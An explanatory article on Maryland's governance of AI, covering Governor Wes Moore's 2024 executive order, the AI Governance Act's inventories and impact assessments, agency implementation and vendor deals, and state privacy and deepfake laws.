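# Maryland Governor Wes Moore's AI executive order and AI policy

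## The January 2024 executive order and the law that followed it

Maryland governs its own agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI) through an executive order and a statute. Governor Wes Moore signed Executive Order 01.01.2024.02 (the 2024 order) on 8 January 2024. It set principles for state agencies and created the AI Subcabinet, a group of department heads and senior officials, to coordinate policy. In May, Moore signed the Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 (the Governance Act), which gave agencies specific duties and deadlines. Maryland's rules for companies and the public are in other laws and in a set of principles that Moore published in September 2026.

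Moore, a Democrat, had never held elected office before he became governor. He wrote *The Other Wes Moore* (2010), which compares his life with that of another Baltimore man named Wes Moore who went to prison for murder, and later ran the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity that funds anti-poverty work. He took office in January 2023 after beating the Republican Dan Cox, and beat Cox again on 3 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore defeats Dan Cox to win second term as Maryland governor* (2026). Maryland governors may serve at most two consecutive four-year terms (Maryland State Archives, 2021), so Moore must leave office by January 2031.

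### What a governor's order can bind

FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Government § 3-401* defines executive orders as those that deal with emergencies, set guidelines or rules of conduct for state employees and agencies, create a unit such as a task force, or reorganize the executive branch. The rules may also apply to people who deal with those agencies. A software vendor that wants a state contract therefore has to accept whatever conditions the governor sets for state purchasing, but those conditions don't apply when it sells the same product to a private hospital.

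Maryland's highest court read this power generously in *McCulloch v. Glendening* (1997). Governor Parris Glendening had used an order to give executive-branch employees limited collective bargaining rights, although the legislature had repeatedly rejected similar bills, and three taxpayers sued. Chief Judge Bell upheld the order as an exercise of the governor's authority to supervise the executive branch. But the order covered only executive-branch employees and left existing statutes in force, and a governor could revoke it at any time.

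A Maryland governor cannot direct how the courts or the General Assembly, the state's legislature, use AI, because they are separate branches. Under Article II, section 24 of the *Maryland Constitution*, as published by Justia, he must also submit a reorganization of the executive branch to the General Assembly if it conflicts with existing law or creates a new government program. The 2024 order stayed within these limits. Katie Savage, the state's information technology secretary, said on the day of the signing that the order needed no legislation, The Baltimore Banner reported.

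### What the 2024 order contains

AGORA's *Maryland State Executive Order 01.01.2024.02 (Use of AI in Maryland State Government)* (2024) reproduces the order's title, which begins "Catalyzing the Responsible and Productive Use of Artificial Intelligence". The order gives equal weight to responsible and productive use, setting safeguards while also trying to get agencies to use more AI.

The order's definition of AI is broad. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2024), the legislative staff's analysis of the later bill, gives the definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. The system takes in information from machines or people, builds a model from it by automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options for information or action. A small statistical model that scores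 applications from ten variables would seem to fit this definition about as well as a chatbot does. The order's provisions on training also single out generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content.

Agencies must follow six principles. *Maryland governor signs executive order guiding AI use*, an Associated Press report published by NBC Washington, describes three of them. Under fairness and equity, agencies must take into account the ways AI can perpetuate harmful biases and act to reduce that risk. Under innovation, the state commits to looking for uses of AI that would improve its services. Under privacy, agencies must build privacy protections into a system's design and collect and process data securely and lawfully. The other three principles are safety, security and resiliency; validity and reliability; and transparency, accountability and explainability.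 In plain terms, a system should withstand faults and attacks and give accurate results consistently, and people should be able to find out how it reached a result and who is responsible for it.

The order's principles are rather general. They require officials to "take steps" against bias, for example, but don't specify which steps or how much bias is too much. The order leaves those decisions to the AI Subcabinet, which is chaired by the secretary of the Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT). Maryland State Archives' *Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet* lists ten officials who are members by virtue of their posts: the heads of the departments for information technology, budget, commerce, general services and labor, the homeland security director, the state's chief officers for data, privacy and information security, and the governor's senior advisor for responsible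 AI. The order directs the subcabinet to promote the principles, advise the governor, recommend policies and coordinate agencies' work, but none of these duties lets it veto an agency's purchase.

The Subcabinet's main product is to be an AI action plan that puts the principles into operation in phases. The plan is to draw on existing guidance such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary federal guide to finding, measuring and reducing the risks of AI systems. It must contain at least four things:

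- a path to the policies, standards, contracts and playbooks that would make any AI tool the state buys adhere to the principles;
- an approach and a timeline for building risk-based assessments of AI tools into state processes;
- a move towards continuous monitoring, so that a tool which met the state's standards when an agency bought it still meets them later;
- continuing legal analysis of how AI affects existing laws, policies and regulations.

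The order also aims to build the state's capacity to use AI. The Subcabinet must find, evaluate and offer training for state workers, particularly on generative AI, and explore ways for academics and people from industry to work for the state on short projects. It must also oversee studies, with recommendations to the governor and the General Assembly, on how AI could affect the workforce, economic development and security in Maryland beyond state government. DoIT must examine what infrastructure the state would need to test AI safely and to help agencies choose projects worth trying. The Department of General Services, which handles state purchasing, must write a repeatable playbook for buying and running small trials and pilots.

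The Office of the Governor of Maryland announced the order alongside three other measures: an in-house team to redesign state websites, a digital accessibility policy and a cybersecurity task force. That context probably explains the tone, since Moore presented the whole package as a software update for state government.

### What it leaves out

The order sets no deadlines for agencies, attaches no penalties and bans no use of AI. UMBC's *Maryland governor signs executive order guiding AI use* (2024), a university summary of the Washington Post's coverage, noted that the order did not specify how the government intended to use the technology. Maryland Matters' *Moore announces focus on AI, updating state computer systems* reported that it also left open what data AI tools might collect from residents, how residents would learn of the collection, and how the police might use AI.

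State Senator Katie Fry Hester, a Democrat who co-chaired the legislature's joint committee on cybersecurity and information technology, liked the six principles and called the announcement "vision setting". But she told Maryland Matters that in her experience "things with timelines and budgets move more quickly around here." Many of the state's computer systems were too old to work with AI, and Hester estimated that modernizing them would cost billions of dollars over ten years. The state had budgeted an average of $65.3 million for such work over the preceding decade. Savage responded that agencies already had budgets for major technology projects.

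In the order's defense, its main task was to set up a body that would write the rules, so it would have been odd to write them first. Moore called the day's announcements the beginning of the work and said he expected legislation. The immediate stakes may also have been low. When legislative analysts asked agencies that winter about Hester's bill, most answered that it would have little or no effect on them because they used no AI systems. The analysts said they lacked the expertise to verify these replies.

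In an interview on 1 October 2026, Moore conceded that elements of the 2024 order are "antiquated now", according to ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026). He attributed this to how quickly the technology is developing, and added: "The operations might move. But my values will never move." The report does not identify the outdated elements, but his distinction between operations and values fits the order. Its six principles could stand largely unchanged in 2026, whereas its program of pilots and introductory training suits a government that has barely started using AI.

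### The Governance Act

Senate Bill 818, with Hester as lead sponsor, supplied the timelines. The Senate passed the final version 45 to 0 and the House of Delegates 136 to 0, and Moore approved it on 9 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *MD SB818* (2024). The law took effect on 1 July.

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-801* describes this as AI that poses a risk to individuals or communities, as DoIT defines it in regulations after consulting the AI Subcabinet. DoIT's definition must include "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. AI is rights-impacting if its output forms a basis for decisions or actions that are significantly likely to affect people's privacy, civil rights or liberties, equal opportunities or access to critical resources. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect human life, well-being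 or critical infrastructure safety.

The main dates are as follows.

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2024 | DoIT adopts policies on high-risk AI. The AI Subcabinet delivers a roadmap for studying AI in state services. |
| 1 June 2025 | Exempt offices and public universities adopt compatible policies. |
| 1 July 2025 | Agencies may no longer buy or deploy a new AI system that does not comply with DoIT's policies. |
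| 1 December 2025 | Agencies complete their first inventories of high-risk AI. The AI Subcabinet reports on whether it is adequate to its task. |
| 31 December 2026 | Agencies finish impact assessments of high-risk systems bought on or after 1 February 2026. |
| 1 July 2027 | Agencies finish impact assessments of high-risk systems bought before 1 February 2026. |

The inventory lists each agency's high-risk systems. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* sets out what each entry covers: the system's name and vendor, its capabilities, its purpose and intended uses, whether it makes decisions independently or supports people who make them, whether an impact assessment was done before deployment, and a summary of the latest assessment. DoIT must publish an aggregated statewide version. It must withhold details that would probably compromise a system's security, but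 the governor, legislators and law enforcement can get them on request.

Impact assessments are central to the Act, but its rules on their timing are weaker than one might expect. An early version of the bill, which appears as struck-out text in the Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024), would have required agencies to assess the likely impact of any AI system before using it. The enacted Act has no such requirement, so an agency could buy a high-risk system in February 2026, run it for ten months and still meet the assessment deadline. The fixed dates do not cover systems that agencies buy after 2026. For those, the operative duty is in Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 3.5-805*, which requires agencies that use high-risk AI to conduct "regular" assessments at intervals that the AI Subcabinet determines.

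The same section bars agencies from buying or deploying new AI that does not comply with DoIT's policies. This is probably the Act's strongest provision, and it applies to every new AI system, not only high-risk ones. DoIT could use it to fix the timing problem by adopting a policy that requires an assessment before launch, which agencies would then have to follow. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-804* requires policies that protect people with "adequate guardrails", cover procurement and continuing assessment, and guide agencies on data privacy. If DoIT learns that a high-risk system may have harmed someone, it must notify the people it determines were affected and tell them about any options for opting out.

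That last duty starts only once someone has alerted DoIT, and a resident who does not know that an agency used AI on her case is unlikely to do so. The Act also provides for guidance on "available" ways of opting out but does not require agencies to offer any. None of the six sections in the Act's AI subtitle creates a fine or a right to sue.

The Act covers only part of the executive branch. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-802* exempts the Attorney General, the Comptroller and the State Treasurer, none of whom the governor appoints, but requires them to adopt "functionally compatible" policies. The Act also covers public universities and Baltimore City Community College, except for AI they use solely for research or academic purposes. They must adopt compatible policies for that AI and report their high-risk systems to DoIT each year.

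The requirements for the roadmap due in December 2024 partly addressed the police question that the press had raised in January. The roadmap had to include a plan to study AI in criminal justice and public safety, including whether the state should use it there at all. The plan also had to cover elections and local schools. These requirements called only for a plan for study, not rules, but they covered more areas than the 2024 order, which had named only workforce, economic development and security.

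It is less clear who would do this work. The legislature's analysts estimated that a late-March version of the bill would cost DoIT about $1.7 million in the first year. They expected $1.5 million of that to go to outside consultants because state salaries were too low to attract people with advanced AI expertise. Several agencies had told the analysts that they would rely on DoIT to carry out their inventories and assessments. If they do, one department will write the standards, assess the systems against them and publish the results. This is efficient, but an agency's own staff may know little about the tools they run.

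### What a later governor could undo

A governor can rescind an executive order with a signature, because the legal definition of an executive order includes the rescission of one, but repealing a statute requires the General Assembly. The Governance Act therefore made the AI Subcabinet, the inventories, the impact assessments and the bar on non-compliant systems harder to undo by putting them in statute. The Subcabinet's members and duties now appear in § 3.5-806 of the code, as published by FindLaw. A later governor who rescinded the 2024 order would still have to keep the Subcabinet and give it "sufficient resources". Legislators had considered a more specific clause that would have let the governor budget up to $3 million a year for the Subcabinet's partnerships and contracts, but it is not in the code.

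However, the Act's codified sections do not list the six principles, so the principles still depend on the order. The preamble expresses similar aims, in language close to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but a preamble imposes no duties.

A governor could also weaken the Act less visibly, without amending it. DoIT's regulations define the outer limit of what counts as high-risk AI, and the Subcabinet decides how often agencies must repeat their assessments. Most of the people who make these decisions are the governor's appointees, so a governor with little interest in the subject could have them read the Act narrowly. They would still have to treat rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI as high-risk.

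### An example: ranking benefit applications

Suppose the state's Department of Human Services buys a tool in March 2026 that ranks applications for cash assistance. Caseworkers still decide every case, but they start at the top of the list, and a family near the bottom waits several weeks longer.

Under the 2024 order alone, the tool counts as AI and the six principles apply. The department should consider whether the ranking disadvantages some groups, protect applicants' data, check that the scores are accurate and be able to explain them. The AI Subcabinet can offer advice. But the order doesn't require the department to file a form or meet a deadline, and if the department decides after a short meeting that the tool is fair, the order doesn't require any further review.

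The tool is very likely high-risk under the Governance Act, because its ranking serves as a basis for action and cash assistance is hard to describe as anything but a critical resource. The drafting history supports this reading, though not quite conclusively. The earlier version of the bill expressly listed government benefits among the critical resources and services it covered, but the legislature replaced the long list with a short general phrase. The deletion reads more like an edit for length than a narrowing of the law, because the general term survived.

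The department can lawfully buy the tool only if the tool complies with the policies of the Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT). It must also list the tool in its inventory as a system that supports human decisions. DoIT's *The State of Maryland’s Responsible AI Policy* requires DoIT to publish the combined inventory annually. Because the purchase came after 1 February 2026, the impact assessment is due by 31 December 2026, when the tool may already have been ordering the queue for nine months. If the department had bought it in January, the deadline would have been July 2027.

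Suppose the tool moves applications with blank fields down the list, and applicants who speak little English leave more fields blank. A legal aid lawyer notices the pattern and writes to DoIT. If DoIT determines that the tool harmed these applicants, it must tell them and explain any way to opt out. The Act does not require anyone to move their applications back up the list or compensate them for the weeks they lost. They would have to seek those remedies under benefits or civil rights law.

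## How Maryland agencies have carried out the order

State agencies were using little AI when they began carrying out the 2024 order. In its *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap*, the Maryland AI Subcabinet described current use as "relatively minimal" and judged that the state's existing risk procedures had been sufficient. GovTech, a trade publication, reported that the General Assembly received the document in January 2025, which was about a month after the Governance Act's deadline.

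The strategy had five goals for 2025: build AI checks into the state's existing process for acquiring software, improve the state's data, replace opportunistic trials with planned ones, raise staff knowledge of AI, and study AI's effects in particular fields. The strategy gave no numbers for these goals. For instance, the AI Subcabinet wanted a higher percentage of state workers to take AI courses but gave neither the current percentage nor a target.

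The studies had firmer dates. Agencies were to share the results with Moore and the General Assembly by December 2025.

| Subject | Lead agencies | Main targets for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State government workforce | Labor; Budget and Management | Skills analysis by June, recommendations by December |
| Wider workforce | Labor; Higher Education Commission | Skills analysis by June, recommendations by December |
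| Critical infrastructure | Governor's Office of Homeland Security | Resource library by June, guidelines by September |
| Local schools | State Department of Education | Teaching guidelines in the fall, recommendations by December |
| Health care and human services | Health; Human Services | Guidelines by March, findings by December |
| Cybersecurity | DoIT | Risk framework and pilots by December |
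| Economic development | Commerce | Economic impact report by December |

Six more studies were to cover data privacy, criminal justice, public safety, licensed occupations, elections and state purchasing.

The state appears to have missed its target for the workforce recommendations. In slides for a Senate committee briefing on 12 February 2026, DoIT and the Department of Labor promised "more soon". According to the slides, Maryland DoIT's *Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), agencies had written reports and recommendations for the 2026 strategy, but the Department of Labor's workforce impact analysis and survey of licensed occupations were still unfinished. In September, WBFF's *Wes Moore says Marylanders have reason 'to be concerned' about AI* (2026) reported that the administration had yet to say what it would do if AI began eliminating jobs. By then, the state's Innovation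 Team had published what it called a preliminary investigation of which occupations AI might affect.

The schools guidance was also late. It was due in the fall of 2025, but the State Department of Education did not start work on it until then. The department had only recently released it when Nachman covered the subject in July 2026 (*Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*, 2026). In August 2026, the state's website still had the 2025 strategy (Maryland DoIT, *Maryland's AI Strategy*).

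### How an agency gets a system approved

The Maryland Department of Information Technology (DoIT) issued interim guidance on generative AI on 9 May 2024, the day Moore signed the Governance Act. DoIT expected to follow it with a fuller policy later that year (Maryland DoIT, 2024). It issued that policy, the Responsible AI Policy, on 23 May 2025, almost six months after the Act's deadline for policies on high-risk AI.

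Maryland DoIT's *The State of Maryland’s Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. BABL AI's company blog post *Maryland Governor Issues Executive Order to Promote Responsible Use of AI* says DoIT updated the guidance in January 2026, but DoIT's own page for the guidance is dated May 2025 and lists version 1.0.

An agency starts by naming an AI lead and defining the problem it wants to solve. It then sends DoIT a request describing the system's purpose, its expected value, how the agency will measure success, and a proposed risk tier. The tier depends on how the system could affect people and what data it handles. Under the policy, a system that handles confidential or restricted data, such as medical or criminal justice records, is high-risk. An agency that is still unsure of the tier should consult DoIT or choose the higher one.

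| Risk tier | Example in the guidance | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ranking residents on their daily behavior | Not use it |
| High | Deciding who qualifies for Medicaid | Assess its impact before launch, reduce the risks, monitor it and keep a person involved in critical decisions |
| Limited | A public chatbot that answers common questions | Be open about the use of AI and run basic tests of fairness and accuracy |
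| Minimal | An email spam filter | Pass the standard technology and security reviews |

A system can be rated high-risk even if it uses only public data. The guidance gives the example of a system that predicts crime hotspots from public data and assigns police to them. DoIT would treat it as high-risk because it could lead to over-policing of some neighborhoods.

DoIT then reviews the request with the agency and may ask for a small trial first or for particular privacy measures. Limited-risk projects can go straight to purchase or development, while high-risk projects may get conditional approval, for example to go live under continuous monitoring. After launch, the agency adds the system to the state's inventory. For a high-risk system, the agency must also track accuracy and errors, sample decisions for bias, give users a way to report problems, and repeat the impact assessment at least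 once a year.

This procedure largely fixes the Governance Act's weak rules on timing. DoIT's policy requires agencies to assess a high-risk system before deploying it, and the Act makes that policy binding for new systems.

The policy requires agencies to submit any new or modified use of AI. But Maryland DoIT's *Request Software or Technology*, the current instructions for state workers, says they may use AI features that a vendor adds to approved software, as long as they follow the policy. This makes sense for a grammar checker but less sense for a case management system that starts scoring applicants after an update, and the instructions don't distinguish between the two. They do offer agencies that handle personal information a meeting with DoIT's AI team.

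### Prohibited uses and AI agents

The policy bans five uses of AI:

- identifying people by their faces or other biometric traits, live and without their knowledge or meaningful consent;
- using computer vision to classify people's expressions, movements or language as emotions or sentiments;
- scoring people on their behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics;
- manipulating people's behavior;
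- fully automated decisions that fall in the "unacceptable risk" tier.

The 2024 order has no ban of this kind, so the list adds to it. The ban on emotion analysis is oddly worded, though. It probably doesn't cover classifying written comments as positive or negative, which state agencies use AI to do, because that doesn't normally involve computer vision.

The policy also defines agentic AI, which the order did not, as systems that can "proactively and autonomously pursue defined goals" in a real or virtual environment. The definition has little effect. The policy lists agentic AI as an example of the fully automated decisions it bans, but that ban applies only to decisions already in the unacceptable-risk tier, where everything is banned anyway. Other agents are sorted into the same four tiers as chatbots. An agent that handled Medicaid claims would be high-risk and would need human oversight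 of critical decisions, but the policy has no separate rules on which state systems an agent may access or which actions it may take without approval. This matters more in late 2026, when agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, than it did when DoIT wrote the policy.

The policy also makes a wide exception for systems already in use. An agency must stop using a system that no longer benefits residents, for instance because a change in how it is used has made it an unacceptable risk. But the head of the agency can grant an exception after reviewing the effects on services, and only has to inform the AI Subcabinet. The policy is more generous to residents here than the Governance Act, because it requires that people affected by such a system receive notice and be able to opt out.

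### Who does the work

Katie Savage oversees most of this work as secretary of DoIT and chair of the AI Subcabinet. The Subcabinet handles statewide decisions, and DoIT's AI Enablement Team does the daily work. Lauren Maffeo, a senior program manager on AI at DoIT, described the approach as "demos, not memos" in StateTech's *Q&A* (2025). She helps agencies define problems that suit AI and set up pilots.

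Nishant Shah was the state's first senior advisor for responsible AI. Michael Boyce succeeded him in late May 2026, according to *Political notes* (Condon and Ford, 2026). Boyce began his career as a refugee officer at the US Department of Homeland Security and later led its AI Corps, a team of about 50 specialists. He also worked on federal AI policy in the Biden White House and ran the AI program at U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with technology.

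Boyce advises Moore, Savage and the AI Subcabinet. The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Announces Senior AI Advisor for State of Maryland* lists his duties as arranging partnerships with companies, coordinating product strategy and the Subcabinet, and developing the state's governing documents. He therefore helps both to bring in AI companies and to revise the rules for their products, which could make the rules more practical but also gives him an interest in keeping them lenient. Boyce told Condon and Ford that the state had done the "zero-to-one building" and now wanted to go "from the one to 10".

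Training began on 24 September 2024, when DoIT announced free online courses from InnovateUS, which trains public servants (Maryland DoIT, *Maryland Department of Information Technology Provides Free AI Training to State Employees*, 2024). The current catalog, Maryland DoIT's *AI Training*, covers risk, generative AI, data privacy, and how to design and run AI projects. It is open to all state staff except contingent workers. Neither source gives enrollment figures, so it is hard to tell whether the share of trained workers has risen as the strategy intended. The Attorney General's office, which is outside the governor's control, has gone further by requiring all its employees to complete AI training from 2026, according to InnovateUS.

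### What agencies use AI for

Most of the state's AI use is office work. By October 2025, almost 43,000 state employees in 59 agencies had access to Google's Gemini assistant, and 12,500 of them were active users, according to Google Cloud's *Maryland and Google Public Sector Partner to Accelerate Statewide AI Adoption* (2025). They used it for tasks such as drafting emails, querying long documents and preparing talking points. Google did not say how often someone had to use Gemini to count as active, and it did not measure any time saved.

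Maryland DoIT's public inventory, *Maryland AI Use Cases*, shows a similar pattern. Many agencies' entries contain the same sentence about using Gemini for drafting, summaries and research. Other uses are more specialized. The State Highway Administration uses AI to predict groundwater depth and soil type, the Office of the Public Defender uses it to examine video and audio evidence, and the State Prosecutor uses it to look for unusual transactions in fraud investigations.

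The inventory is not very reliable. One agency's Zoom assistant is titled "Predictive Healthcare Analytics", although its description is about meeting transcripts. Another agency's use of Grammarly to write emails is listed as "Legacy Code Modernization". Many entries describe what an agency plans to do, and one is about a health department user who wants to turn off Gemini's features in Gmail. DoIT seems to have compiled at least part of the list from software requests without much editing.

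The larger problem is that the inventory has only three columns, for the system, a title and the use. Residents cannot tell from it which systems are high-risk, whether they make decisions independently, or whether anyone has assessed them. The Governance Act requires agencies to report all of this to DoIT, so the state should have the information.

The best-documented public service is a bilingual chatbot for SUN Bucks, which helps families buy food for children during the summer. The state launched the chatbot in June 2025 using Anthropic's Claude model. DoIT told the Senate committee that it had had 17,000 users and 48,000 interactions by February 2026. But the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership* credited the chatbot with helping more than 600,000 Marylanders receive benefits. That appears to be the number of people in the whole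 program, most of whom cannot have been helped by the chatbot, even if many users were parents of several children.

The governor's office also highlights an agent that helps drivers of state vehicles find the nearest and cheapest approved vendor for oil changes, tire rotations and other services. The Department of Budget and Management built it with Gemini. The office's *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab to Upscale AI Adoption* forecast savings of $1 million to $1.5 million a year. The state has not published measured savings or the number of drivers who use the agent, which readers would need to check the forecast.

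Moore announced the AI Innovation Lab in late May 2026. It is a team of state employees within DoIT, led by Pat McLoughlin, who also runs the state's benefits platform. Agencies can test tools there in a closed environment, use ready-made software for chatbots and get help turning a pilot into a permanent service. The lab also offers the state's first red teaming for AI, in which specialists attack a tool before launch to find its weaknesses. The announcement included no budget or staff numbers.

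Similarly, a 2026 law, Senate Bill 597, created an AI partnership within the University System of Maryland, with a fellowship and an "AI Incubation Lab" to assist state agencies, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The Maryland General Assembly gave the partnership until 1 December 2026 to write a strategic plan.

### Agreements with AI companies

On 13 November 2025, Moore announced an agreement with Anthropic and the technology company Percepta. He had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that summer. Under the agreement, a Claude-powered assistant will help residents apply for food aid, Medicaid and cash assistance. Anthropic says caseworkers will use Claude to check eligibility and documents, more than 150,000 of which the state processes by hand each month. Percepta's engineers work inside agencies, mainly on permits and licenses.

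Few terms of the partnership are public. The announcement gave no price and did not say what the companies may do with residents' data, though Axios' *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* (2025) reported that the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay. The Diamondback (2025), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, noted that officials also gave no targets, timelines or number of workers who would get Claude. The Rockefeller Foundation described these workers as "a subset of power users". In Route Fifty's *Maryland partners with tech companies to build an AI-ready workforce* (2025), Shah said the partnership was meant to help staff learn where AI suits their work and move ideas from trials into regular use.

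Checking eligibility with Claude needs the most scrutiny. DoIT's guidance lists tools that decide eligibility as high-risk, and its interim guidance prohibits using commercial generative AI to make sensitive decisions about individual benefits. The state could reasonably reply that caseworkers still make the decisions, though a caseworker with a long queue may not often overrule a tool that has already checked the documents. The inventory's entries for the Department of Human Services and DoIT do not mention this use, perhaps because it has not yet begun.

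The clearest result so far, though also a projection, comes from Percepta's earlier pilot of a tool with the Department of the Environment. The tool lets people find documents about a site without asking staff. Maryland DoIT (2026) told a House committee in January that it expected the tool to save about 300 staff hours a month, roughly the time of two full-time employees, and to halve the number of public records requests.

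Under Google's simpler arrangement, agencies that already paid for Google Workspace, its office software, got Gemini at no additional cost. Savage said the tools met the state's "stringent privacy, security, and ethical standards", but the joint announcement did not include the data terms. Staff may not have known the terms either, since the Department of Budget and Management's only inventory entry is from a user asking which classes of data are allowed in Gemini.

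The state does not appear to have a comparable agreement with OpenAI. Individual agencies use ChatGPT, and some have or want its paid business versions. DoIT and the Department of the Environment planned to find out how many employees were using ChatGPT, partly because of security concerns.

### Criticism from unions and legislators

At the February 2026 Senate briefing, Donna Edwards of the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, argued that workers should be able to negotiate how AI is used, what data it collects and how it affects evaluations and staffing. She said public agencies should engage with unions before adopting AI and set an example for other employers.

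The state's position is friendly but less specific. The 2025 strategy said that AI should "enhance, rather than replace, human workers" and promised meetings with labor leaders, and the Department of Labor told the same Senate committee that its consultations were continuing. However, the Responsible AI Policy does not require agencies to consult unions or their own staff before launching a system. Moore's September 2026 principles, *Protecting Marylanders in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, include giving workers a voice in how AI is used.

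Senator Hester's 2024 warning that old computer systems would hold the state back has also proved fairly accurate. In its January 2026 House briefing, DoIT acknowledged that state technology projects costing over $5 million "have historically underperformed". It said it was responding by splitting projects into smaller stages, tracking them publicly and sending in teams to help agencies. Its Maryland Digital Service, which does much of this work, grew from 22 to 49 staff between 2024 and 2025.

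## Rules for companies and the public: privacy, deepfakes and the 2026 framework

Maryland has no general AI law for companies. Chambers describes a mixture of a broad privacy statute, narrow laws on particular uses of AI, and older rules on consumer protection and discrimination that apply whether or not a computer made the decision. Most of the narrow laws date from 2025 and 2026. Moore proposes to go further in his 2026 framework, but it has no legal force of its own.

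### The Online Data Privacy Act

Moore signed the Maryland Online Data Privacy Act on 9 May 2024, the same day as the Governance Act. It regulates what businesses do with personal data, which many AI systems depend on. The Act applies to businesses that handle the data of at least 35,000 Maryland residents a year, or 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. State agencies are exempt, so the Act would not help a family whose benefit application a state tool ranked too low.

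The central rule is data minimization, which means a business may collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the customer asked for. Most other states let a company collect whatever it needs for the purposes in its privacy notice, so a company can justify almost any collection by writing a long enough notice. In Maryland, a grocery app may collect an address to deliver food, but it would struggle to justify recording how long a customer looks at each product to train a sales model. But the Act does not treat publicly available information as personal data, so it probably has little effect on developers who train models on text and images from the open web.

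The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health, race, religion, immigration status, biometric traits or precise location. A business may collect or use this data only when strictly necessary for the service the customer requested, and may not sell it. Businesses also may not sell the data of people they know or should know are under 18, or use it to target advertising at them.

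Residents can opt out of some profiling, meaning automated processing that predicts things like a person's finances, health or behavior. This right covers only "solely automated" decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. If a landlord's software scores applicants and an employee then clicks "reject", the landlord could argue that the decision was not solely automated. The Act also excludes people acting as employees, so it does little about software that monitors or ranks staff.

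Businesses must regularly assess any processing that carries a heightened risk of harm, including each algorithm they use for it. Profiling counts if it could foreseeably lead to unfair treatment, an unlawful disparate impact or financial injury. This is the closest Maryland comes to requiring private companies to test AI for bias. The Attorney General can demand to see the assessments, but the public cannot.

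According to Chambers, the Act took effect on 1 October 2025 and enforcement began on 1 April 2026. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, by treating a violation as an unfair, abusive or deceptive trade practice. Residents cannot sue under it. Until 1 April 2027, the Attorney General may give a business time to correct a violation before taking action. It is therefore too early to judge how much the Act will change what AI companies do.

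### Three laws on deepfakes

Synthetic media, or deepfakes, are images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Moore has signed three bills on them.

| Law | Signed | In force | Conduct it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 360 (2025) | 22 April 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Distributing sexual images of a person without consent | 2 years in prison and a $5,000 fine |
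| SB 141 (2026), Chapter 444 | 12 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | Using deepfakes to mislead voters or people signing petitions | 5 years and $5,000 |
| SB 8 (2026), Chapter 445 | 12 May 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Using AI or deepfakes for harmful impersonation or false records | 5 years and $10,000, or 10 years and $15,000 with two or more victims |

SB 360 defined "visual representation" for the existing crime of revenge porn. It also let victims sue anyone who distributed the image, either for invasion of privacy or for defamation per se, in which the court presumes the damage. UMBC's *Maryland General Assembly*, a tracker of the state's deepfake bills, reports that a separate 2025 bill on sexual deepfakes stalled partly because it duplicated SB 360.

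SB 141 was more contentious. The House of Delegates passed it 85 to 38, according to Maryland General Assembly records. The bill made Maryland the 30th state to enact a law on election deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) requires a prosecutor to prove that the accused created, used or shared a deepfake to produce materially false information, either knowingly or with reckless disregard. The accused must also have intended to affect whether or how someone votes, misrepresent how an election works, or influence whether someone signs a petition. Finally, the deepfake must have harmed a voter, potential voter or petition, or the accused must have intended it to. The law doesn't define this harm, so it is unclear whether deceiving a voter is enough.

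Satire and parody are exempt. News sites and periodicals are exempt if they clearly state that the material does not show what the candidate really said or did. Broadcasters are exempt if they:

- must air a candidate's advertisement under federal law;
- show the deepfake as part of genuine news coverage and warn the audience about it;
- were paid to air it and made a good-faith effort to establish that it was not deceptive.

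Online platforms keep their immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects them from most liability for what users post. The State Administrator of Elections can ask a court to order the removal of false election information, but cannot seek an order against a platform that merely carries someone else's post. If an anonymous account abroad posts a fake video of a candidate, the administrator may have nobody to take to court. The administrator's duty to publish corrections is simpler and probably more useful. After a credible report of false information about voting procedures, results or rights, the administrator must publish accurate information, whether or not the falsehood involved AI.

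SB 8, which expanded the state's identity fraud statute, passed the House 132 to 0 and the Senate 45 to 0, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2026). Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), it is now a felony to use AI or a deepfake, knowingly and with fraudulent intent, to cause harm by impersonating or falsely depicting someone. Harm means physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damages. It is also a felony to create or distribute false records with AI to harm someone, obtain their personal information or get something of value. Victims can sue for an injunction and other relief.

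The definition of a deepfake excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. It includes audio recordings, but the test is whether an ordinary person would take an "image" for a real, identifiable human being, which is awkward to apply to a cloned voice. Prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging the use of "artificial intelligence" instead, which SB 8 defines very broadly, using the Governance Act's definition.

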